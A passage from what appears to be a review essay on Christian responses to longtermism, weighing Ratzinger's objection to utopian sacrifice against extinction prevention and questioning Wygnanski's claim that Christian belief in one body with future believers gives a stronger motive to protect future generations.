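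Ratzinger's objection is a good one against anyone who would sacrifice the present for a utopia. It doesn't apply to preventing extinction, because protection against a pandemic also benefits the people who pay for it. MacAskill, who has himself warned about utopias, would agree with much of the objection. Among longtermists, Ratzinger would have opposed only those who expect people or machines to bring history to a perfect end.

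Wygnanski mainly wants to find a motive for protecting future generations, because people who can see that they ought to do so often don't do much about it. Selfish people have nothing to gain from the distant future, sympathy is strongest for people we can see, and loyalty weakens as the group gets larger. He thinks Christians have an advantage because they believe they belong to one body with everyone who will ever follow Christ, and can love future people as members of it.

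That could be true, but he offers no evidence that Christians do more than others to prevent catastrophe. If most Christians think extinction can't happen, as the survey Torres cites suggests, they are unlikely to make sacrifices to prevent it. Wygnanski may have to persuade his fellow Christians that the danger is real before the motive he describes can lead them to act.
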